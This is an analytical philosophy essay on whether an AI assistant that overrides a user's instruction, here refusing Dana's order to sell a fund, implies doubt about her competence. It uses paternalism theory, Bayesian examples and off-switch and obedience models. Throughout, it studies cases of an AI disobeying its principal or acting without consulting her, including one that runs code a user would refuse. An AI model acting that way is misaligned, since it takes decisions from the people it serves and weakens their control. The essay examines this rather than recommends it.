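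Shemmer (2011) argues in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* that what my informed self could reasonably want me to want is limited by what it could reliably convey to me. We can adapt this into a rough test by asking whether someone could convey the missing understanding to Dana as she is now. If they could, and she would then cancel the order, she lacked information. If they couldn't, she may need an experience she has not had, which is still a kind of ignorance, or she may be unable to follow percentages, which is a problem with her reasoning.

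In *Internal and External Paternalism*, the philosopher Nir Ben-Moshe mentions a patient who values her health but is prone to errors in statistical reasoning. She will never see that a treatment that will very probably help her is worth having. More facts about the treatment would not solve her problem. A doctor who overrides her decision doubts her reasoning, even if he says that she doesn't understand the evidence.

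Dana may have missed the announcement because she never checks the news before selling. If the assistant thinks this is careless, it is criticizing her practical reasoning. But the missing news is enough to explain today's order, and a careful investor who had missed it would have given the same one. The assistant's opinion of her habits should be recorded separately, because it may or may not have influenced the decision.

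### Reasoning and will

When Dana miscalculates or panics, she already has the relevant facts. The assistant expects her order to defeat her own aims because she has reasoned badly or lost her nerve, and Quong's definition covers both kinds of failing. So the assistant does judge her competence negatively, although the judgment may be mild. We still need to say which ability the assistant doubts and how seriously.

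In *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, Cholbi (2016) divides practical reasoning into three powers and illustrates them with a recovered alcoholic who deceives her adult son to keep him from drinking.

Recognition is the power to see that an end has some merit. The mother could bypass it by keeping alcohol out of his life, choosing restaurants that don't serve it and driving away friends who drink, so that he never thinks of drinking as an option. Discrimination is the power to choose among the ends one recognizes. She could bypass this by exaggerating the dangers of alcohol, which would leave drinking among his options but distort how he weighed it. Satisfaction is the power to carry out a choice, which requires sensible means and self-control. If he had already decided not to drink, she could bypass it by hiding an invitation to a bar.

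Cholbi thinks these interventions show different degrees of mistrust. Hiding the invitation shows modest mistrust, because the mother accepts the aim her son has chosen and doubts only that he will stick to it. Exaggerating the dangers shows moderate mistrust, because she doesn't trust him to weigh the matter correctly. Keeping him ignorant of alcohol shows deep mistrust, because she doesn't trust him even to consider it. The powers build on one another, since we can choose only among ends we recognize, and what we choose determines what counts as carrying it out. Cholbi intends the ranking to apply only when the end is the same. Someone might object far more to being kept from the church she has chosen than to interference with how she chooses pasta.

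On this scheme, an assistant that corrects Dana's miscalculation doubts her power of satisfaction. It agrees that she should have as large a pension as possible but thinks she has chosen the wrong means. One could also count arithmetic among the other cognitive abilities that Cholbi says an agent needs, but the assistant would still accept her aims.

Panic is less straightforward because fear can interfere at different points. If Dana still says she wants to hold the fund but can't bear to watch it fall, the assistant doubts her power of satisfaction. If fear has persuaded her that safety matters more than her pension, the assistant doubts her power of discrimination, which is a greater mistrust. The assistant should also examine her reasons for selling before it attributes the sale to panic, because even a frightened investor can have good reasons.

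We can't tell from the act alone which of Dana's powers the assistant doubts, because in every variant it stops her from carrying out her choice. Cholbi warns that an act can show less mistrust than the helper has, because helpers tend to use the easiest method. An assistant that thought Dana's whole idea of a good life was foolish might still do no more than leave her fund alone. We therefore have to use the assistant's reasons to identify which power it doubts.

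Someone can agree with Dana's aims and still have such doubts, just as Malcolm wanted Angus to quit smoking but doubted his willpower. Thoma thinks correcting only someone's means is still paternalism, though perhaps a less troubling kind. She questions whether the intervention is justified: if we defer to people even when they are wrong about what is ultimately good for them, why shouldn't we also defer when they are wrong about how to get it?

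### Errors that everybody makes

The assistant may reply that everybody misplaces decimal points and many people panic in a crash, so it has said nothing bad about Dana in particular. This is partly right. It would be absurd to call her incompetent because she can't read every financial report published this morning, since nobody can. But panic is different, because someone who panics has fallen short of a standard that she and others often meet.

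Anyone who believes that everyone loses control in a crash also believes that Dana does. Quong's definition doesn't require the helper to think he would do better. Cholbi reports that this was Quong's main reason for defining paternalism by a negative judgment instead of a judgment of inferiority. A helper may doubt someone's willpower without thinking his own is stronger. So the assistant can't escape the charge by saying it would doubt anyone in her position.

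Cholbi argues that respecting people's rational agency has to mean respecting it when they make mistakes, because anything we can do well we can also do badly. He is replying to advocates of paternalism, such as the philosopher Sarah Conly, who argue that our powers of choice are unreliable, from which one might conclude that there is little wrong with overriding them. He holds that as long as someone is at least minimally competent, we should largely set aside our evidence about how well she reasons. This is an argument against acting on mistrust, but it doesn't deny that the mistrust exists or that the evidence supports it.

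The reply is strongest when Dana has made only a single slip. Like the pianist's wrong note, one misplaced decimal point doesn't show that she lacks an ability. We can test whether the assistant doubts her ability by asking what it expects to happen if she checks her work. If it expects her to find the error straight away, it has predicted little more than a mistake, though it is then harder to explain why it didn't just point the mistake out. If it expects her to get the same wrong answer again, it doubts her reasoning in this situation, which is a negative judgment in Quong's sense.

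### Conflicting aims

Dana's difficulty is that she gives priority to whichever aim she is thinking about, retiring on time or helping her daughter. The assistant believes that a more coherent Dana would put her pension first and keep the fund. Wanting both doesn't show that anything is wrong with her, since most people want more than they can afford.

Ben-Moshe treats this sort of inconsistency as evidence that a person might decide differently under better conditions. He imagines a Jehovah's Witness who says he most values obeying God, even if refusing blood will kill him, and also says he most values seeing his daughter graduate next spring. Ben-Moshe thinks the contradiction gives us some reason to doubt that the refusal is fully the man's own. But it gives us no reason to favour the graduation. A more coherent version of him might decide that God comes first and that he had exaggerated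 how much the graduation mattered to him.

There may be no single answer that a coherent person would give. Thoma discusses shoppers who are more likely to choose food at eye level, and who choose more filling food for a later day if they are hungry when they decide. Some economists look for consistent preferences underneath such choices. Thoma thinks people's underlying desires for taste, health and low cost may be too vague to determine one ranking of the options, in which case each of the inconsistent choices is permissible. She defends an approach by the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, which leaves the question open in such cases and doesn't assume that one of the choices was an error.

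If Dana's aims are like this, selling the fund and keeping it are both permissible ways to settle the conflict. The assistant need not doubt her ability to prefer the pension, but it can't claim to be acting on her idealized preference, because she doesn't have one. It has made a choice for her that her aims didn't determine.

If the assistant has grounds for saying that she would put her pension first, those grounds usually point to another shortcoming. Perhaps she decided last year that her pension should come first in any such conflict. Then the assistant must explain why today's order doesn't show that she has changed her mind. If she has forgotten that decision, a reminder would be enough. If she remembers it but can't stick to it, the assistant doubts her willpower. If the assistant thinks she gives her daughter too much weight by her own standards, it doubts her power of discrimination.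 Calling her inconsistent therefore doesn't identify which ability the assistant doubts.

### Different values

In the remaining variant, Dana wants a boat and has made no mistake about what it costs or how she will feel about it, but the assistant says that a wiser Dana would value other things. This could mean that Dana is bad at seeing what is worth wanting. If so, the assistant doubts either her power of discrimination or her power of recognition, and its mistrust is more serious than when it corrects her sums. Cholbi explains in the same way why people object more to strong paternalism, which overrides a person's ends, than to weak paternalism, which overrides only her choice of means.

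The assistant could instead be assuming only that Dana's values will change. Many people care more about security at sixty than they did at forty, and this doesn't show that they were poor judges at forty. An assistant that acts now on her later values might think nothing bad about her abilities. But it has replaced one of her ends with another, and it needs a reason to call the new end hers. Thoma similarly argues that hypothetical preferences in general represent a person's own interests only if we could reach them by sound reasoning from what she currently cares about, without changing her most basic concerns.

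That condition is easier to meet if Dana already wants to be a different sort of person. Rosati objected that full-information accounts can't deal properly with questions about what kind of person to be, because they identify someone with her current motivations, and her ideals may conflict with those. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that we can treat a person's ideals as part of her motivations. If Dana has long wanted to become more prudent, keeping the fund serves something she cares about now. But the assistant must then explain why she isn't living up to her ideal, and it will probably mention her willpower or judgment, which again casts doubt on her ability.

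Ben-Moshe would count the assistant's act as paternalism even if it promoted only what Dana's ideal self would value. He describes Mr. R., who is paralysed from the neck down after a riding accident and needs a ventilator to breathe. A few days after the accident, Mr. R. asks the doctors to disconnect the ventilator, though he had told his wife two years earlier that he would never prefer death, whatever his physical condition. An intern wants to refuse because she thinks the trauma has distorted who he is.

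Ben-Moshe calls this internal paternalism, because the intern judges the request by Mr. R.'s own values. Those might be the values he has long lived by (his true self) or the values he would hold if he were more coherent or could imagine his options more fully (his ideal self). A doctor who gives a Jehovah's Witness blood because society considers the patient's religion mistaken is practising external paternalism. Ben-Moshe thinks the internal kind is easier to justify, especially if the patient could come to accept the standard by thinking it over. But it is still paternalism on Ben-Moshe's broad definition, because the helper interferes for the person's own good and against the person's current values.

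This definition doesn't require the helper to doubt the person's abilities. Ben-Moshe stipulates that Mr. R. has no cognitive impairment and is fully capable of making the decision. But the intern's explanation seems to include a doubt, since she thinks trauma has cut him off from his own values. Ben-Moshe adds that Mr. R. may be too preoccupied with the accident to think his way back to them. That sounds like a judgment about how well he is coping emotionally, which would make it negative in Quong's sense. Ben-Moshe thinks that if Mr. R. still wanted to die after discussing it at length, the doctors should accept that this may be what he really values. An intern who still refused would need another reason, which might just be that she prefers his old values to his new ones.

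On the opposing view, serving what a person would want under better conditions need not be paternalistic. Ben-Moshe notes that the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg raised this possibility about soft paternalism, which intervenes only when a choice is not fully voluntary or informed. In John Stuart Mill's standard example, a man is about to cross an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him. Someone may pull him back without really infringing his liberty, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. Sobel's account of desire adds some support, since he says that our informed desires are what we would ordinarily call what we "really want" and need not feel alien to us. For example, a visitor who asks local people where to eat doesn't think they are imposing a foreign taste on her.

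These examples are convincing because the man and the visitor keep their original values. The man wants to stay dry and the visitor wants a good dinner, and each lacks only a fact. The examples don't show that an assistant could replace Dana's love of boats with a concern for security and still be doing what she really wants. If the assistant thinks she would hate owning a boat once she had spent a wet week on one, it is correcting her forecast, and Sobel's reasoning applies. That reasoning doesn't apply if she would enjoy owning the boat and the assistant still thinks she should want something else.

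Whichever view is right, we can't tell from the label what the helper thinks of the person. Soft paternalism covers helping people who don't know about the bridge and people whose judgment is clouded, but only clouded judgment gives the helper a reason to doubt someone's abilities. Ben-Moshe's internal paternalism likewise covers helpers who think someone can't cope and helpers who only expect him to change his mind.

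### When a doubt about reasoning is relabelled as missing information

The most likely mistake in this step is to describe every shortcoming as a lack of information. Helpers have a motive to do this, because "she didn't know" is kinder than "she can't think straight". It is also easy. When Dana miscalculates, one can say that she doesn't know what moving would save her; when she panics, that she doesn't know how she will feel next month; and when she wants the boat, that she doesn't know what matters in life. If every shortcoming were described this way, nobody would ever count as reasoning badly, and Quong's proviso would excuse every substitution.

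One safeguard is to state the missing fact without the conclusion that the assistant wants Dana to reach. "The fund will cut its charge to 0.4%" is a fact she could have missed, while "She would be better off staying" is a conclusion she should have drawn from it. The assistant can then consider what Dana would do if she learned the fact and nothing else about her changed. If it expects her to cancel the order, she lacked the information. If it expects her to sell anyway, the idealization is correcting some other shortcoming, and the assistant should say which.

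Bernheim's test for mistaken choices, which Thoma describes, makes a similar distinction. A choice counts as a mistake only if the person's picture of the options conflicts with the information available to her, and she would have chosen another available option without that error. Dana meets the first condition when she misplaces the decimal point, because the correct figures were in front of her, but not when the announcement hasn't reached her. The second condition excludes people who make an error but would have chosen the same thing without it. If Dana misplaces the decimal point but would have sold anyway to buy the boat, correcting her arithmetic doesn't give the assistant a conflicting preference to act on.

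Real cases often combine shortcomings. Dana may have missed the announcement and also be frightened by the market. The assistant should imagine correcting one shortcoming at a time. If reading the announcement would be enough to make her keep the fund, the assistant need not appeal to her fear. If she would keep the fund only after reading the announcement and calming down, the assistant's estimate of what she would want depends partly on a doubt about her emotional control, and calling the imagined Dana "better informed" omits that doubt.

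The table below gives the result for each idealization, using Quong's sense of a negative judgment.

| Idealization | Ability doubted | Degree of mistrust | Is there a negative judgment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More information (missed news) | None | None | No |
| Fuller understanding of known facts | None if only experience could supply it. Practical reasoning if she could have worked it out. | None or modest | Only if the helper thinks she could have worked it out and failed to |
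| Better reasoning (miscalculation) | Satisfaction: choosing means to her own ends | Modest | Yes, if the helper thinks she would not find the error herself. A single slip supports only a forecast of error. |
| Steadier will (panic) | Satisfaction, or discrimination if fear has changed her priorities | Modest or moderate | Yes |
| Greater coherence (conflicting aims) | Discrimination, if she has weighed her aims badly by her own standards | Moderate | Only if the helper thinks she weighed them badly. If her aims leave the matter open, she has no idealized preference to act on. |
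| Growth of values (the "wiser" Dana) | Recognition or discrimination if "wiser" means a better judge of what is worthwhile. None if it means only that her values will change. | Moderate or deep, or none | Yes if the helper thinks she judges ends badly. No if it only replaces one end with another. |

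## Calculating whether doubt about ability drives the decision

An assistant can doubt Dana's reasoning and still hold her fund for some other reason, so we need to find out whether the doubt affects its decision. If the assistant works with probabilities, we can remove the doubt from its calculation and see whether the decision changes.

### Two systems that both hold the fund

The figures in this example are invented. Dana orders her assistant to sell. Before considering the order, the assistant looks at her record of what she decided in similar weeks and how she felt about it later. From this record, it estimates a probability of 0.8 that she would prefer to hold under better conditions and 0.2 that she would prefer to sell.

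How far the order should shift this estimate depends on how well her orders match her idealized preference. If she would prefer selling, she says "sell" with probability 0.95. If she would prefer holding, she says "sell" with probability *e*, the chance of an error. Given that she has said "sell", the probability that she would prefer holding is

0.8*e* / (0.8*e* + 0.19),

where 0.19 is 0.2 × 0.95. This is Bayes' rule, the standard way of updating a probability on new evidence. An assistant that does whatever is more likely to be right will hold the fund if the result is above one half, which happens when *e* is above 0.2375.

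An error can have several causes. Dana may have missed some news, or she may have worded the order ambiguously and meant a smaller fund with a similar name. She may also have reasoned badly, which in this example includes panic and any other failing that Quong's definition covers. Suppose two systems estimate the causes differently:

| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Stale news | 0.18 | 0.02 |
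| Ambiguous wording | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Faulty reasoning | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Total *e* | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Probability that she would prefer holding | 0.54, so it holds | 0.54, so it holds |
| The same with faulty reasoning set to zero | 0.52, so it holds | 0.20, so it sells |

Dana would see no difference between the two systems, since both hold the fund with the same confidence. But if we set the probability of faulty reasoning to zero and change nothing else, System 1 still holds the fund and System 2 obeys her. System 1 does assign a small probability to her reasoning being faulty, but doubt about her ability changes only System 2's decision.

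System 1 is therefore the kind of case that would refute the implication claim. If acting on a guess about ambiguous wording is interpretation and not substitution, we can move the 0.08 into stale news without changing any of the totals. The result also doesn't depend on the 0.95, some of which may reflect bad reasoning in the other direction. If we raise it to 1 as well, System 1's final figure is 0.51 and it still holds.

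Few helpers have figures like these, but we can run the same test by changing the evidence. If we tell each system that Dana read this morning's announcement before she gave the order, System 1 should sell, because its estimate drops to 0.30 without the stale news, and System 2 should keep holding. If we instead tell them that she slept on the decision and an accountant checked her sums, System 2 should sell and System 1 should hold. We can also ask a human helper what they would have done in each case, although people can't always answer that reliably.

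### When removing one doubt changes nothing

The test fails when there is more doubt than it takes to change the decision. Suppose a third system assigns 0.25 to stale news, 0.25 to faulty reasoning and nothing to wording, for a total of 0.50. The resulting probability is 0.68, so the system holds the fund. If we remove either the doubt about the news or the doubt about her reasoning, the probability falls to 0.51 and the system still holds. The test therefore seems to show that neither doubt affected the decision, even though the system would have sold if we had removed both.

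We shouldn't clear this system of acting on a negative judgment, because its doubt about Dana's reasoning was enough by itself to make it hold the fund, even though the other doubt was also enough. A better test is whether adding the doubt about reasoning to any combination of the other doubts, including none, would change the decision. In the third system, adding it to no other doubts changes the decision from selling to holding. In System 1, the 0.02 never changes the decision, whichever of the other doubts we keep.

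The answer also depends on how cautious the assistant is about overriding Dana. One half is the right threshold only if wrongly holding the fund is as bad as wrongly selling it. If wrongly holding is twice as bad, the assistant should hold only when the probability is above two thirds, which requires *e* to be above 0.475. Systems 1 and 2 would then both sell. System 2's estimate of Dana's reasoning would be as low as before, but it would follow her order. System 3 would still barely hold, and now removing either doubt would make it sell. So whether a low opinion of Dana's reasoning leads to a substitution depends on a threshold that has nothing to do with her abilities.

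### Trusting her record over her word

The results of these calculations depend heavily on the figure of 0.8 for Dana's record. With a record that gave even odds, the assistant would hold the fund only if *e* were above 0.95. With a record of 0.95 in favour of holding, *e* would need to be only just above 0.05. System 2 would then hold the fund even without its doubt about her reasoning, because the remaining 0.06 from news and wording would be enough.

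Trusting the record over what Dana says today requires some belief that her orders can go wrong. If *e* were zero, her saying "sell" would settle the matter, however strong the contrary evidence in the record. But that belief can be about news or wording. The record is made up of her own decisions, so the assistant is weighing some of Dana's judgments against another, and it need not think she is a poor judge in general.

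If the record shows what she has chosen when calm and informed, it is evidence of what she values. But if it shows that she reversed eight of her last ten orders to sell, it is a record of mistakes, and 0.8 is the probability that this order is also a mistake. The assistant would then be counting her errors twice if it also applied *e*. Since such a record shows how likely an error is but not why she would make it, there is no separate doubt about her ability that could be removed from the calculation.

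The record may also be out of date, because people change their minds. An assistant might underestimate the chance that Dana has changed hers because it thinks her incapable of a considered change, which would be a negative judgment, or simply because its designers gave it a crude forecasting method.

A strong record can outweigh the choices of even a perfectly rational person. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a robot helping someone build one of two shapes from blocks. The person knows which shape she wants, and the robot must infer this from her moves. At one point, placing a block at the side is the only sensible move for her shape, but it is one of two equally sensible moves for the other. If the robot initially assigns probability *b* to her shape, her move can raise this to at most 2*b*/(1 + *b*). When *b* is 0.2, as it would be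 on a record like Dana's, the result is one third, and the robot builds the wrong shape. Whenever *b* is below one third, she cannot prevent this.

The robot in this example has no doubt about her rationality. It overrides her because her moves are ambiguous and its expectations are strong. To fix this, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose that the robot treat her moves as chosen partly to inform it. In games of this kind, she can then convey either goal, whatever the robot initially expected. An assistant could likewise reason that Dana knows her own record, so if she says "sell" despite it, she probably means to tell it something new.

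### What "irrational" means in models of obedience

AI researchers were studying when a machine should defer to a person well before today's assistants existed. Their best-known results can look like proofs that acting on a person's idealized preferences implies a negative judgment of their competence, because the results link a machine's disobedience to human irrationality.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that wants whatever is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. The robot can carry out its plan at once, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait, which gives the human a chance to stop it. If the human is rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, because she will stop the plan only if it is bad for her. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad for her. But if the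 robot is certain what the plan is worth to her, waiting is best only if she is rational.

For a human who sometimes errs, they derive a formula for the robot's incentive to wait. If its belief about the plan's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the incentive is

σ²*r* − |μ|*c*,

where *r* is the average rate at which her chance of approving the plan rises with its value to her, and *c* is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. A robot therefore defers less when her choices are a poor guide to her interests, and also when it is already confident about what she wants. This is the same trade-off as the one between Dana's record and *e*.

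A year later, in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) considered a human who gives a series of orders to a robot that learns her preferences from them. They proved that the robot that serves her best obeys every order if and only if she is rational. In their simulations, the robot became less obedient as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best for her. The less rational she was, the more the robot could eventually help her by disobeying, though it also took longer to learn what she wanted.

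But Milli and colleagues call a human rational only if she always gives the order that is best by her own preferences. By that demanding standard, Dana is irrational if she ever makes a typing error or misses an announcement, and so is everyone else. Applied to real people, the theorem shows only that disobeying them can produce better results when their orders are sometimes mistaken. Predicting that people will sometimes make mistakes does not amount to a negative judgment in Quong's sense.

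The models leave out most causes of error. In them, the human knows her own preferences and makes mistakes only because of random noise, whose size depends on a single number, β. With β set at 1, the formula in *The Off-Switch Game* gives her about a 27% chance of wrongly stopping a plan worth 1 unit to her, but only a 0.7% chance if the plan is worth 5. She therefore errs mainly when little is at stake, whereas a frightened investor may well judge worst when she has most to lose. This kind of noise is more like a slip of the finger than like the failings on Quong's list.

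Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also discuss a real lack of ability. They say a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. They add that the argument wouldn't apply to an adult with a physical disability, because the problem is the toddler's limited capacity to reason. So a robot in these models may disobey because it doubts someone's ability, but it could also disobey for other reasons.

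Later work has made the other reasons explicit. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) assumes a perfectly rational human who lacks some of the AI's information. In one example, a woman wants some files deleted. Only she knows whether her computer runs the old or the new version of its operating system, and only the AI knows which version the deletion code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely. Old code gains 3 points on the old system and loses 1 on the new one. New code crashes the old system, which loses 5 points, and gains 5 on the new one.

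If the AI always waits for her decision, the best she can do is refuse on the old system and approve on the new one, which earns an average of 1 point. If the AI instead runs old code immediately and consults her only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. On the old system, this means running code that she would have refused. The AI bypasses her because neither of them can see the whole situation, not because it doubts her reasoning. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) similarly assumes that a guide dog and its handler both act rationally, and that the dog disobeys only when it can see a danger that the handler can't. These models undermine the inference from disobedience to doubt about competence, though we can't infer from them what motivates any particular assistant.

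### Separating the causes of error

A system that records only one overall level of noise can't be used to determine whether doubt about a person's ability drives its decisions, because it has no separate estimate for faulty reasoning. We could make the system look respectful or contemptuous by describing the same number differently. Researchers also have other reasons to separate the causes of poor choices. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), for instance, argues that noise doesn't account for all the ways people fall short of the best choice, and calls for richer models of how people reason.

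The separation can change the estimate of what someone wants. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who eats out three times, twice at a doughnut shop and once at a vegetarian café. A model that allows only for noise infers that she prefers doughnuts. The paper's model also allows for temptation, and it gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café, partly because of the routes she takes. In another example, a long detour could mean that she is avoiding temptation, or that she is heading for a noodle shop she doesn't know is closed. Only the first explanation has to do with her willpower.

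This makes it harder to avoid negative judgments by treating all errors as noise. An assistant that did so might conclude that a smoker who wants to quit simply likes smoking, which is kinder to his willpower but misunderstands him. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes treating people's answers as less reliable in situations where bias is likely. An assistant built this way could trust Dana's orders less during a crash than at other times. If the adjustment were for panic, the calculation would explicitly include doubt about her emotional control, and we could remove that doubt to see whether the decision changed.

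Some causes are hard to classify. *More Than Irrational* (2025) attributes apparently irrational behaviour to imperfect memory. Forgetting a fact leaves Dana with less information, but repeatedly forgetting her plans may make her worse at carrying them out. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025) separates errors in calculation from passing influences on choice, such as guessing. If Dana sells on a whim, she may still have calculated correctly.

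A designer also can't settle the matter just by watching what Dana does. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone doesn't determine which part of it comes from someone's preferences and which from flaws in how she pursues them. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. If Dana keeps selling in crashes, she may be panicking, or she may care more about avoiding losses than her assistant assumes. To choose between these explanations, the designer has to assume something about what counts as reasoning well. The figure of 0.22 for faulty reasoning in System 2 could therefore reflect its designer's assumptions as much as Dana's behaviour.

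A designer can also make a sound order look like an error by leaving out something the person cares about. Milli and colleagues found that when a robot's model had such omissions, the robot was less obedient than it should have been and could do worse than one that always obeyed. If Dana's assistant knows about her pension but not about her daughter's house, a sensible order to sell will look like a mistake. Including irrelevant considerations was much safer, since it made the robot more obedient. Milli and colleagues concluded that, for now, designers should make robots err on the side of obedience.

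Evidence from outside the models suggests missing information is a common cause of bad instructions. In *BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), software experts read 100 conversations between users and coding agents and judged that 47 began with an incomplete or incorrect instruction. They attributed 25 of the 47 to the user's limited view of the project and 17 to the user's preferences, experience or expertise. The other 5 were unrelated to the user's state of mind. The agents recognized the problem and acted on it in only 9 of the 47 cases.

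These figures don't give a value for *e*, because the researchers sampled only conversations of more than eight turns and had no separate category for poor reasoning. Some of the 17 users, and perhaps some of the 25, may have drawn bad conclusions from what they could see. But an assistant that assumed bad reasoning whenever a user gave a flawed instruction would often be wrong.

### Preferences that are hard to put into words

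Ambiguous wording had its own row in the table because a person can know what she wants and still describe it badly. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, the economists Keaton Ellis and Wanying Huang tested how well people describe their preferences between lotteries. The 267 participants each chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them, and then made 13 new choices themselves. Ellis and Huang gave one AI agent a participant's earlier choices and another the written instructions, and compared how well the two predicted the new choices.

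The agent with the choices was right 74% of the time and the agent with the instructions 71%. An agent that knew nothing about the participant was right 65% of the time, so the instructions helped. But two earlier choices helped as much as the instructions, provided those choices weren't from the easiest questions. Choices worked better for 46% of participants, instructions worked better for 28%, and the two worked equally well for the rest.

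The problem seems to be mainly in how participants wrote their instructions. When an AI wrote the instructions after seeing a participant's 13 choices, the agent given those instructions was right 73% of the time, about as often as the agent given the choices themselves. So it was possible to put the preferences into words, but participants often didn't manage it. Their instructions averaged 239 characters, compared with 1,546 for the AI's.

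This difficulty isn't a lack of competence in Quong's strict sense. Someone who can pick out the coat she wants in a shop may be unable to describe it over the telephone, and this casts no doubt on her rationality, willpower or emotional control. Quong also mentions the ability to manage a situation, and managing an assistant arguably includes telling it what to do, which is a real skill that people can lack. But when a tourist mispronounces his order and the waiter brings the dish he pointed to, the waiter doubts only the tourist's command of the language.

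It would be different if Dana couldn't say what she wanted because she hadn't worked it out. The experiment offers some evidence on this. Some participants showed a well-known inconsistency. They preferred a sure prize to a gamble for a larger one, but switched to the gamble when the chances of winning either prize shrank in proportion. For each additional instance of this or a related pattern, predictions based on a participant's instructions were 4.1 percentage points less accurate, and predictions based on their choices were 2.6 points less accurate. An economist who regards such patterns as irrational might conclude that these people reason less well. Ellis and Huang suggest instead that these participants' preferences may have more dimensions and so be harder to describe.

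Participants were also poor at telling which method suited them. When one agent did better than the other, only 56% had chosen to delegate to the better one, which is not reliably different from chance. But they had to choose before either agent had made any predictions, so this is weak evidence of bad judgment.

The experiment also shows that a model can favor a person's past choices over her instructions for reasons unrelated to any judgment of her. The main results came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and the experimenters repeated the analysis with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. They gave each model a participant's choices and her instructions. When the two implied different answers, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. The experimenters think the companies' training methods may explain the difference. If so, whether an assistant follows Dana's past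 choices or her written instructions could depend on which company's model she uses, even if both models would rate her equally competent.

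## Asking why the person was not told or consulted

It is easy to check whether the assistant sent Dana a message, even when it is hard to find out why it thought her order was a mistake. If it departed from her words only because she lacked information, giving her the information would remove that reason. She would read about the fund's lower charge and cancel or confirm the order. So if an assistant says it held the fund because she hadn't seen the news, we should ask why it didn't show her the news.

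Sometimes a person isn't told because someone distrusts their judgment. Galley (2026), in *The Ethics of Persuasion*, describes David, a professor on his way to give a lecture on vaccine misinformation. In a diner he meets Rebecca, a pregnant waitress who plans to refuse all vaccines for her child. David doesn't share his arguments with her because he thinks she is incapable of weighing them. Galley, who is writing about moral and political disagreements, considers this silence paternalistic. Quong might not, since David isn't trying to improve Rebecca's good, but David has still judged her competence negatively. He will present the same arguments to his audience later, which suggests asking whether someone else would have been told. If Dana's assistant would have forwarded the announcement to an accountant who gave the same order, it should explain why it didn't forward it to her.

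### Changing the bridge case one fact at a time

Mill's rescuer has a good reason for not warning the man at the unsafe bridge before seizing him: there is no time. In Enoch's (2017) version of the case, in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, the rescuer and the walker may share no language, and the interpreter has not arrived. Enoch uses the case to introduce hypothetical consent, the consent someone would give under specified conditions. The walker actively refuses to consent, so the rescuer is overriding an expressed preference. But stopping him implies no judgment of his competence, because the rescuer expects him to turn back as soon as he understands.

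Now suppose there is time to speak. The bridge is a hundred metres away, both men speak English, and the rescuer tackles the walker without a word. The walker is still ignorant of the danger, but that no longer explains the tackle, since the rescuer could have warned him in one sentence. The rescuer may have expected the walker to ignore a warning, which would mean he doubted the walker's judgment. But he may have acted out of habit, so his silence is only evidence of a negative judgment. The same is true in Enoch's version if the interpreter arrives and the rescuer sends her away.

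Suppose instead that the rescuer does warn the walker, who thanks him and walks on. Unless the walker misheard or took the warning for a joke, the rescuer can no longer appeal to missing information. If he still claims to be serving the walker's idealized preference, he must be imagining a walker who differs in some other way, perhaps one who is more rational or less reckless, and so he doubts the real walker's judgment. He might instead accept that the walker is thinking clearly, perhaps because the walker's dog is stranded on the far side, and hold him back because he can't bear to watch. But then he isn't acting on the walker's idealized preference.

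Mill's verdict changes at a similar point. His example in *On Liberty* is a person about to cross a bridge known to be unsafe. When there is only a danger, he thinks nobody but the walker can judge whether his motive is worth the risk, so others should warn him and then let him go. Mill makes exceptions for a child, someone delirious, and someone too excited or absorbed to reflect properly, all of whom have immature or impaired powers of reasoning. So when there is only a danger, Mill allows others to use force for the walker's own sake only if they have made a negative judgment of his competence, at least for the moment.

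Feinberg's soft paternalism, which covers ignorant choices as well as clouded ones, gives similar results. Trout's *A Restriction Maybe, But Is It Paternalism?* quotes Feinberg's formulation, which also lets the state intervene temporarily to find out whether someone's conduct is voluntary. Applied to individuals, this would let the rescuer stop the ignorant walker, and briefly stop the one who walked on to make sure he understood. To keep stopping him after that, the rescuer has to find some other defect, such as derangement.

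*Liberalism and Public Health Ethics* adds that the state must use the least intrusive feasible measure. If the problem is ignorance and the person can listen, that usually means telling him. On this view, Dana's assistant could hold the fund for as long as it took to send her the announcement and get an answer.

Trout has a broader idea of being fully informed, which includes knowing how one is prone to bias, and he argues that correcting people's biases need not be paternalistic. But the assistant could supply that information too, by warning Dana that frightened investors often sell at the wrong time. If it expects her to panic anyway, it doubts her emotional control, whether or not Trout would call its intervention paternalistic.

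### When asking is worth the cost

We can use the invented figures for Dana's case to estimate how much distrust it takes to justify not asking. Let a wrong outcome cost 1. Under the earlier probability model, there was a 0.54 chance that Dana would prefer holding, so holding without asking has an expected loss of 0.46. Suppose the assistant instead gives her the facts, asks whether she still wants to sell, and does what she says. This costs *c* for the interruption, plus *r*, the chance that an informed Dana still answers wrongly. Declining to ask makes sense only if

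*c* + *r* > 0.46.

When Dana missed the news, the mistaken sale would have lost her $1,000. If that is the cost of a wrong outcome, setting *c* at 0.01 values her time and annoyance at $10. The assistant would then have to think that an informed Dana would err about 45% of the time, close to the 50% of a coin toss, to justify not asking her. That is far more than an occasional slip, even though Dana would have the facts and a second chance to think. Unless something other than her abilities explains the expected errors, the assistant has made a negative judgment in Quong's sense.

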